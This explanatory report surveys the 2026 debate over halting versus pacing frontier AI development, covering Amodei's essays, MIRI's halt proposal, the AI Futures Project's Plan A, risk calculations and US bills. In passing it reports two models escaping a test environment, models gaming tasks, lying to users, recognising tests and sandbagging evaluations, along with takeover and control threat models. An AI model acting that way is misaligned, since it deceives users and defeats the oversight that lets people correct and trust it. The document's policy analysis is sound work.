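The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the second essay. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car in either case.

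The argument for halting AI development rather than slowing it depends on how poorly people can understand and predict AI systems. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when these systems will develop dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) responds to an essay by Amodei, who acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Capability can also rise quickly past the level where people expect trouble. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

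Slowing down in fog works as long as drivers can see further than the distance they need to stop. For AI, this means that tests have to reveal a danger early enough for a company or government to act on it. The escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in July 2026 is mixed evidence on whether tests can do this. It shows that alarming behaviour can appear well before a catastrophe, but also that the warning may itself be the failure that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

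A company can slow down by leaving longer gaps between models or by making each model a smaller improvement on the last. Smaller improvements reduce the chance of jumping straight from a safe model to a dangerous one, but longer gaps do so only if testers use them to find something that changes the company's plans. Anthropic is trialling a longer gap. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström estimates that this would add less than three months over six generations of models, and it doesn't limit how much more capable the next model may be.

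Advocates of a halt also want governments to intervene before a model exists, which is earlier than most regulation does. *The Three Filters*, a personal essay by Amadori, who works at ControlAI, argues that most plans for surviving superintelligence end in war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. Replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, Amadori wrote that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment. Scher and colleagues give a practical reason. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control everybody who might run a copy, as well as everybody who might train another model. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a model.

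Uncertainty about where the danger begins is also a problem for advocates of a halt, because nobody can show that today's models are safe or that the next five would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use and limit new training runs to slightly below the scale of some of them, which is a guess with a safety margin. They can defend the guess by arguing that a country that stops too early loses some years of progress and can start again, whereas one that stops too late may not get another chance. That is a good argument for caution, but it depends on how much the lost years are worth, which we can't infer from our uncertainty about where the danger begins.

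### What would the extra time be for?

Slowing down is useful if AI companies know what to do with the extra time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks they roughly do. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely more than he argues for it.

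MIRI thinks nobody has such a method. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. People can still craft requests that get models to produce what their makers tried to prevent. Models also find ways to score well on a task without doing it, and sometimes lie to their users. The paper's examples, which date from 2025 or earlier, make it hard to be confident that a solution is close, though they do not prove that one is decades away. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

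Lifland and MIRI both criticise Amodei, but their positions differ. Lifland supports waiting periods and several of Amodei's other proposals, and mainly wants much more delay than they would provide. MIRI wants governments to prepare for a halt of unknown length, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Scher and colleagues allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

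The companies' most ambitious answer is to have AI do the safety research, so that a short delay would produce as much work as humans could do in many years. Scher and colleagues warn that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with it. The plan might still work if people could check the results, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but no comparable check exists for a claim that a superintelligence will behave well.

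Some critics go further and deny that a solution is possible. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American from early in the debate, Tamlyn Hunt argued that any method of control would be probabilistic, and that a superintelligence would find whatever hole it left. His argument proves less than he claims, because every safety measure is probabilistic, including those in aircraft and nuclear power stations. The remaining chance of failure only has to be small enough, and no evidence supports Hunt's figure of two in a trillion for success. His conclusion is also odd, because he asked for a pause to hold a public debate. If no solution can exist, a debate will not produce one, and he should have asked for a permanent ban.

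The opposite objection is that stopping AI development would also stop safety research. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment work is almost inseparable from capability work. It treats the years before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment, in which safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and made little progress through theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

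That history is a poor guide to what a halt would be like now. Researchers would keep today's models, which are far more capable than anything available in 2020, and could study them for years without having to start again every few months. But the objection does expose a tension in MIRI's case. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, so researchers restricted to current models may never encounter the problems they most need to solve. MIRI accepts this because, it argues, people who encountered those problems in a real superintelligence would not survive to learn from them. If both points are true, a halt would need theoretical breakthroughs of a kind the field has not yet produced.

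### Why not stop later?

Many people who favour going slower would support a halt if the evidence became bad enough. Advocates of stopping now reply that a halt may no longer be possible by then.

Advocates of a halt are partly concerned about money. Quartz reports that Amodei himself, in a January 2026 essay, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Investors who have paid for data centres expect to earn their money back from future models, and they can hire lobbyists. Governments that treat AI as a source of growth or military strength develop similar interests.

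The technical argument is that researchers keep finding methods that need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today. If the trend continued, it would take about 3,700 after three years, about 410 after five, and fewer than two after ten. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find 410, and nobody could supervise every pair. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone gave an efficiency gain of about seven times.

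The trend may not last ten years, and methods that work in a huge data centre may not work on a handful of chips. But even a much slower decline would make a late halt harder to enforce than an early one. A halt that covers only large training runs would have the same problem, because research would keep making smaller runs more powerful. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

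Delaying a halt also gives governments time to build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist yet on a large scale. If companies train a model that can do most AI research by itself, limiting new training runs will no longer be enough, because that model could keep finding better methods.

Dependence on AI is a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, because under most proposals for a halt, a hospital or a bank could keep the models it already relies on. Those who depend on the next model are mainly the companies building it, their investors and governments that expect to gain from it.

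Governments have sometimes banned a product long after it became entrenched. ControlAI compares the AI companies' public relations to that of the oil industry, which defended leaded petrol from the 1920s. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. However, refiners had other additives to use, and the world could survive decades of delay, though lead did terrible harm to children's health. Superintelligence may have no substitute, and the world may not survive a similar delay in banning it.

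Political support for intervention has grown since 2023, along with investment in AI. A halt might therefore become easier to win in a vote but harder to enforce. MIRI accepts that the political will for its full agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with smaller measures that build towards it.

If waiting is harmful, somebody has to stop first, and advocates disagree about whether one company should stop alone. Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country, because otherwise less cautious developers will overtake those who stop. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Supporters call this SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander criticised the strategy in the autumn of 2026, although he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott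 Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Some proposals fall between slowing down and a full halt. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training frontier models, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company could begin without a treaty, because it would only have to decide which of its own projects to stop. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China.

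### Power that citizens cannot win back

According to the argument from lost leverage, AI may eventually take away voters' ability to replace the people responsible when a policy goes badly. That ability is a reason to try things gradually, because it lets democracies correct some of their many mistakes at the next election.

MIRI's version of the argument concerns a small group of people with a superintelligence that obeys them. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present path, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology, and they see few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule after that. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute hold that developers need public consent before they build such systems.

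There is some historical reason to doubt that people who lose political power can never regain it. Many countries have returned to democracy after decades of dictatorship, and oil states have tended to become more democratic as their production fell. But those rulers still needed soldiers, officials and workers, and a government that ran its army and offices with AI would not. A permanent loss of power is plausible in a society that has automated nearly everything, but much less plausible in one where AI does a third of the jobs.

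This makes it an argument for stopping before that point. Slower development might give voters time to notice where they are, although rising incomes could hide it from them.

The premise is also a problem for MIRI's kind of halt. If governments lifted it as soon as researchers knew how to make superintelligence obedient, companies could then safely replace everybody. Scher and colleagues say that world leaders may also want to require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before development resumes. Someone concerned mainly with democratic control would have to insist on those requirements.

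### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows when a halt would be safer than pacing. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose six more steps in capability lie between today's models and superintelligence, and each carries a 3% chance of irreversible loss, meaning extinction or a permanent end to democratic control. The chance of avoiding such a loss is 97% at each step and 0.97⁶, or 83.3%, across all six, so the total risk is 16.7%.

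Six steps carry the same 16.7% total risk whether they take two years or twenty, as long as the risk of each step stays the same. This is the simplest form of the advocates' point about speed and destination. But if people use the extra time to halve the risk of each step from 3% to 1.5%, the total falls to 1 − 0.985⁶ = 8.7%.

A halt can fail, for example because a government cheats or a new government withdraws. If the chance of failure is *q*, and a failed halt leads to the same six steps with the original 3% risk at each, the total risk is *q* × 16.7%.

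| What happens | Chance of irreversible loss |
|---|---|
| Six steps at full speed | 16.7% |
| Six steps more slowly, with the same risk per step | 16.7% |
| Six steps more slowly, with half the risk per step | 8.7% |
| A halt with a 25% chance of failing | 4.2% |
| A halt with a 50% chance of failing | 8.4% |
| A halt with a 75% chance of failing | 12.5% |

The halt is safer than successful pacing only if *q* is below about 0.52. That is a demanding threshold for an agreement that might have to last for decades, and MIRI researchers say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards against cheating would work. But pacing can also fail. If there were a 40% chance that slowing down left the risk of each step unchanged, the expected risk under pacing would be 11.9%, and a halt would be safer for any *q* below about 0.71.

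The model leaves out the risk from existing AI systems. People could misuse them during a halt, and better AI might have helped defend against that misuse. If this adds a 0.2% chance of a comparable catastrophe each year, the added risk over a twenty-year halt is 3.9%. If pacing would have removed this risk immediately, an assumption generous to pacing, the halt is safer only when *q* is below about 0.30. If each new model instead created new opportunities for misuse, including this risk would favour the halt.

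The calculation also leaves out the benefits that a halt would give up, which might include medicines, cheaper energy and greater wealth. The halt with a 25% chance of failing lowers the risk by about 4.5 percentage points compared with successful pacing. If irreversible loss means everyone's death, 4.5% of eight billion people is 360 million lives in expectation. A twenty-year halt would lead to as many deaths only if more capable AI would have prevented 18 million every year, or nearly a third of all deaths in the world. People who think AI will soon cure most diseases may find that believable. The calculation includes only people now alive, so anyone who also cares about future generations will put a higher value on avoiding extinction. The comparison also changes completely if the risk per step is 0.03% rather than 3%.

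### Does a halt only postpone the danger too?

In the calculation, a halt that does not fail reduces the risk to zero, but this is true only if nobody ever takes the six steps or if researchers make them safe first. If a halt ends after thirty years with no better methods, the world faces the same 16.7% risk. Supporters of pacing can therefore reply that if extra time is useless without a method, as the advocates argue, it is also useless during a halt.

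A halt needs an exit condition that somebody could meet and that others could recognise as met. MIRI's suggestions include an alignment field with a record of several years of solving the problems it takes on, and an established consensus that its methods work. But it is hard to see how researchers could show that a method works on superintelligence without a superintelligence to test it on. The halt may become a permanent ban if governments apply the condition strictly, and it becomes a long pause if they grow tired of waiting and apply it loosely.

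Advocates who think superintelligence would be fatal can regard postponement as a large benefit in itself, since thirty more years is much of a lifetime. Others don't mind if the condition for ending the halt is never met; Soares, for example, would count a permanent ban as a success.

MIRI's official proposal is based on the argument that a halt makes it less dangerous not to know whether the next step is safe. Those who want to resume would bear the burden of proof, so companies could not go ahead merely because the risk was uncertain. Scher and colleagues add that leaders who prepared for a long halt could still end it early, but leaders who planned for a short one might run out of time.

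This answer does not guarantee a solution, and it works only if the halt holds and people use the time it gives them. If the six steps eventually went ahead at 0.5% each, the total risk for a successful halt would be 3.0%, and the halt would be safer than successful pacing as long as *q* was below about 0.42. To get the risk that low, governments would have to fund alignment research every year, even with no new models appearing to alarm them. If they stopped the training runs and then cut the research budget because the emergency seemed to be over, researchers would have much more time but lack the money to use it.

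## Why do some think pacing and staged regulation are enough?

Supporters of pacing would slow the development of new models and hold back any that fail their tests. They accept much of what advocates of a halt say about the danger, but they think companies and governments can reduce it while development continues. Dario Amodei made the best-known case for this in three essays between June and November 2026.

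### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares slowing down to study those models' risks with trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Critics of a pause had long argued that safety research needs capable models. Amodei agrees, and concludes that such models now exist and that it is worth slowing down to study them.

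Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. The first was that AI had started to improve much more quickly, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second was the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, after which he feared that more capable systems with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

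He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since rivals who jointly hold back their products can look like a cartel.
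3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The other two depend on it, because a promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't check whether the company is keeping it. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff.

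He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, which he expects "will still seem fast". He believes that if researchers spent even "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but some evidence suggests that a year of safety research could now achieve more than it used to. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Over a similar period of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. However, that problem had a score, which researchers don't yet have for how a superintelligence would behave.

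Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study where a company should get extra computing power for safety research. One option is to take it from customer use, which would reduce service without changing when new capabilities arrive. In the model, doing this early lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

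Gan's model supports Amodei's belief that the risk depends on what companies do, not only on whether they keep building. It gives less support to his hope of making the risk very small, since even the better of the two cases leaves about a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe. The model's estimates also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has been able to measure.

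Amodei also gives a democratic reason for slowing down. He writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would give people more time to deliberate. More time would help legislators, who can take several years to pass a law. But Amodei expects companies to keep building more capable systems during the debate, so citizens could lose the option of not having replacement AI while they were still discussing how to use it.

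### The five principles

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned from what companies might agree on to what American law should require. In it Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In terms of the six-step calculation in the previous section, he thinks better training, tests and safeguards can lower the risk of each step. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five things he wants a law to include:

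1. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and give the sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each frontier model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, and could also block its training or its use inside the company.
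3. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei recommends a required waiting period of 60 to 90 days between finishing a more capable model and using it to develop further models. If a company finished a model on 1 March and the wait was 60 days, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model until the end of April. Testers would have those two months to look for problems before the new model influenced its successors. Amodei compares this to lowering a control rod into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction, but the comparison is only partly apt because research would continue with the older model. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026),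 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect a much shorter delay than he hopes for.

A longer wait would also mean that voters and legislators usually see a new model before a company uses it for AI research. At present a company can use a new model internally for months while almost nobody outside knows what it can do. In August the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that companies would then probably release each model to the public before using it to build the next one.

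The fifth principle is the broadest and the hardest to turn into law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the general idea and thinks halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but he complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice. Even its supporters imagine very different speeds. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement in July, said he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Progress would be slower only than it would be without any limit.

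In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project have since proposed that a regulator cap the share of computing power a company can use for research into new capabilities. The company would be free to earn money with the rest. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean think a 15% cap from January 2027 would provide about a year of extra time, which they regard as probably too little on its own.

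Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Under his proposal, compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz, who thinks Amodei's plans for safety fall far short, strongly agrees with him on both points.

### Why he thinks stopping is "infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to develop AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The second reason is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

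The argument about authoritarian states favours pacing over a long halt, because the United States could slow down on its own for a limited time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Amodei would protect that lead with stricter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better security against theft. Such measures might preserve the lead through a delay of a year or so, but a halt lasting decades would need China's cooperation. If the danger can be dealt with in a year or two, pacing is much easier to arrange than a halt.

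His other two reasons both depend on whether companies can build superintelligence safely. If they can, every year of delay postpones cures and other benefits for no good reason, but if they can't, nobody will be around to enjoy those benefits. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that superintelligence couldn't be built safely leaves the decision to the company. He warns against relying only on big technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that refused to cooperate could put the public at risk, however well the others behaved.

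### What Anthropic has done, and what it stands to gain

Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to at least January, and has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 others to follow, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

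Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, and few companies voluntarily give a rival six weeks. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is less impressive, at less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

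Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in a record-breaking listing, and the price then fell below the initial $83 for a time. In June, it had called for a way to coordinate a pause only days after confidentially filing for that sale. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy that attracts regulation to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had gone further in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

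This interest could influence the proposal in either direction. Testing and evaluators would cost large companies less, relative to their income, than small ones, and a law that slows every company also protects whoever is ahead. But a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to delay its next product in the month it went public. Anthropic's interest is clearest in the choice between slowing and stopping. Under pacing it could keep selling better models every year, while a long halt would leave it with its current ones when investors are paying for future growth. This is a reason to want outside evidence for Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely, though it doesn't make him wrong about whether slowing or stopping is safer.

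Other company heads have mostly agreed with him about speed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call in September. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said alongside Amodei at Davos in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Yet on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models. An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want to go first. This is the best argument for a law, and a reason not to count the executives' agreement as progress until one exists.

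### How staged regulation would work in law

Staged regulation already governs aircraft and medicines, whose makers have to pass tests before they can sell a new product. Amodei proposed treating frontier models similarly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

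Amodei had not asked for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Badly aimed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws, such as California's SB 53, that make companies disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. Regulators could use what they learned to write stricter rules later. In June, he added that the most powerful AI might eventually resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need even stricter regulation.

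By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. This change matters because a company can use AI to build better AI without releasing it. A regulator who inspected only finished products might learn of a dangerous model after it had helped to design its successor. Supporters of staged regulation can point to the change as an example of rules becoming stricter as the evidence of danger gets stronger. Their critics can answer that the June version was out of date within five months, before Congress had passed any of it.

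Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Timing and limits |
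|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models it found to be dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model without approval | The company would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | Dangerous models; it could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

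The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. But if the president signed it in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. Two or three generations of models could appear in the meantime, and Amodei already thought in June that the policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

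The MONITOR Act differs in who has to act first. If the government may block a dangerous model, officials have to find the danger and make their case, whereas a company that needs approval has to persuade officials before it can release the model. Advocates of a halt want the same shift in the burden of proof, although an approval requirement would apply it to one model at a time.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University said he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might work with Democrats because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

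Governments can also set the conditions for slowing down in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power to new applications or to making automated research safer. Under an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), every developer would suspend related work when one developer's model failed a test, and would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A company would then lose less by reporting a dangerous result, because its rivals, which may well be close to the same danger, would have to pause too.

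### Can regulators rely on the tests?

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they cannot yet show that it is safe. If testers find no sign that a model can help with a biological weapon, they may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A company could also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, although the AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could often detect this by training the model further on those skills. A law that allows any model in which testers find nothing dangerous will sometimes allow a dangerous one.

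Supporters of regulation reply that governments usually make decisions without proof. Drug regulators approve medicines whose rare side effects are still unknown, and refuse others that might have been harmless. The AI Futures Project would apply the same reasoning to AI companies as a whole. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would set a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. Assessors could count their own ignorance as part of the risk, so a company that could not explain its model's behaviour would get a higher estimate than one that could.

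Their example shows how hard it would be to set the ceiling. They imagine that racing through the most dangerous period at full speed would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that good regulation in the United States alone could lower this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. With three leading companies, they put the average risk at about 1% per company per month. If those risks are independent, the total over eighteen months is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. To keep the total to 1% over that period, each company would have to stay below about 1 in 5,400 per month. By comparison, American aircraft rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

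So regulators can act before tests are perfect, but their uncertainty may lead them to refuse nearly everything. If assessors could not rule out a 1% monthly risk of takeover, and the legal limit were 1 in 5,400, no company could train its next model until researchers had learned much more. In effect, the law would impose a conditional halt. Amodei's hope of keeping the risk very small while progress continues depends on assessors finding that the true risk is already low, or that companies can lower it quickly.

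A system based on judgement is also easier to abuse. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and the AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A cap on research computing that applies equally to everyone leaves less room for either kind of abuse. But the cap is cruder, because it slows safe and dangerous research alike, and most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak.

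The tests also leave out the danger that most concerns people worried about democratic control. A model could pass every test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and still be able to replace most office workers. In June, Amodei separately suggested insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if job losses became large and permanent, a basic income or a capital account for every citizen. He thinks lasting job losses are undesirable and dangerous, but admits they may be an intrinsic result of AI's ability to do what human minds do. He would also make autonomous weapons subject to court orders, legislation and the authority of senior human officials.

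These are sensible policies, and some would preserve part of the leverage described earlier. But an extra year or two is little time to enact them, and a basic income would leave people dependent on the government that pays it. Supporters of staged regulation have a better answer. No American agency currently has clear legal authority to stop the training of a dangerous model. Once a law created a regulator with evaluators inside the companies, an elected government could extend the regulator's powers to cover the replacement of workers or the concentration of power, much as Amodei wanted to extend them from the release of models to their training. Citizens would gain an institution they could use while their votes and labour still gave them leverage.

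### Plan A

Much of the AI Futures Project's work on domestic rules is meant to prepare for a larger plan, which the group published in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The paper gives a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* that he wanted the change to happen over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

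Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, explains its stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China agree to joint control of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train more capable models under a shared limit on capability, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Development resumes only when the researchers are confident of the results.

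The plan is slow by the AI industry's standards, but its authors don't want it to be slower than necessary. Alexander thinks an agreement that went fifty years without reaching its goal would probably collapse, as arms control treaties have, or become unenforceable as training grew cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He wants the wealth AI could bring, and thinks people can enjoy it only if they avoid the risks.

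Lifland's December reply to Amodei shows where the group and Amodei disagree. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland wants, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. The pause he proposes would give the two governments time to negotiate one. Under Amodei's plan, training would continue throughout, and agreement with China would be welcome but not essential.

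| | Amodei's pacing | AI Futures Project | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development now | Continues, with delays | Pauses during negotiations, then resumes slowly | Stops |
| Time it aims to gain | A year or two | About a decade | Possibly several decades |
| Agreement it depends on | American law, with other countries if possible | A deal between the United States and China | A treaty that covers every country |
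| What lets development speed up again | Safeguards that have caught up | Confidence that AI at the human level is aligned | Wide agreement that alignment methods work |

Plan A agrees with MIRI that nobody is close to making superintelligence safe, that research should stop for now and that governments should enforce the halt together. It agrees with Amodei that development should resume in stages and that superintelligence is worth reaching. Under the plan, AI at the level of top human experts would do most of the safety research. MIRI would not trust such systems with that work, but Alexander answers that the plan relies on containing them and does not assume they are trustworthy at the start.

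It is less clear whether Plan A would preserve democratic control. It would spread access to AI across many companies and countries, making it less likely that one company or ruler could dominate the rest. But under the plan, AI systems become able to do most white-collar work in the 2030s, and people receive a "citizen's dividend" that grows from $25,000 a year to $1.6 million within two years. Around 2040, humans give AI the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, so that nobody can use them for a coup. Presidents and parliaments still decide everyday policy. Alexander writes that the AI systems, being fully aligned, "continue to let humans run" that part of government.

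This could protect citizens better than human generals do if the researchers have got alignment right, since an aligned system would refuse a would-be dictator's orders every time. But if they are wrong, citizens will not be able to reverse the decision through strikes, an army or elections. Someone mainly concerned with democratic control could therefore support Plan A up to the pause in the mid-2030s and insist on a vote before anyone went beyond it.

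## How much time would the proposed slowdowns buy?

Most of the measures that Amodei and American legislators have proposed would buy weeks or months. The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which runs a computer model of AI progress with and without each measure. These estimates are rough, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the estimates give some idea of what safety researchers or legislators could do in the extra time.

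### How AI that does AI research shortens the time

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and rely on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervise the work.

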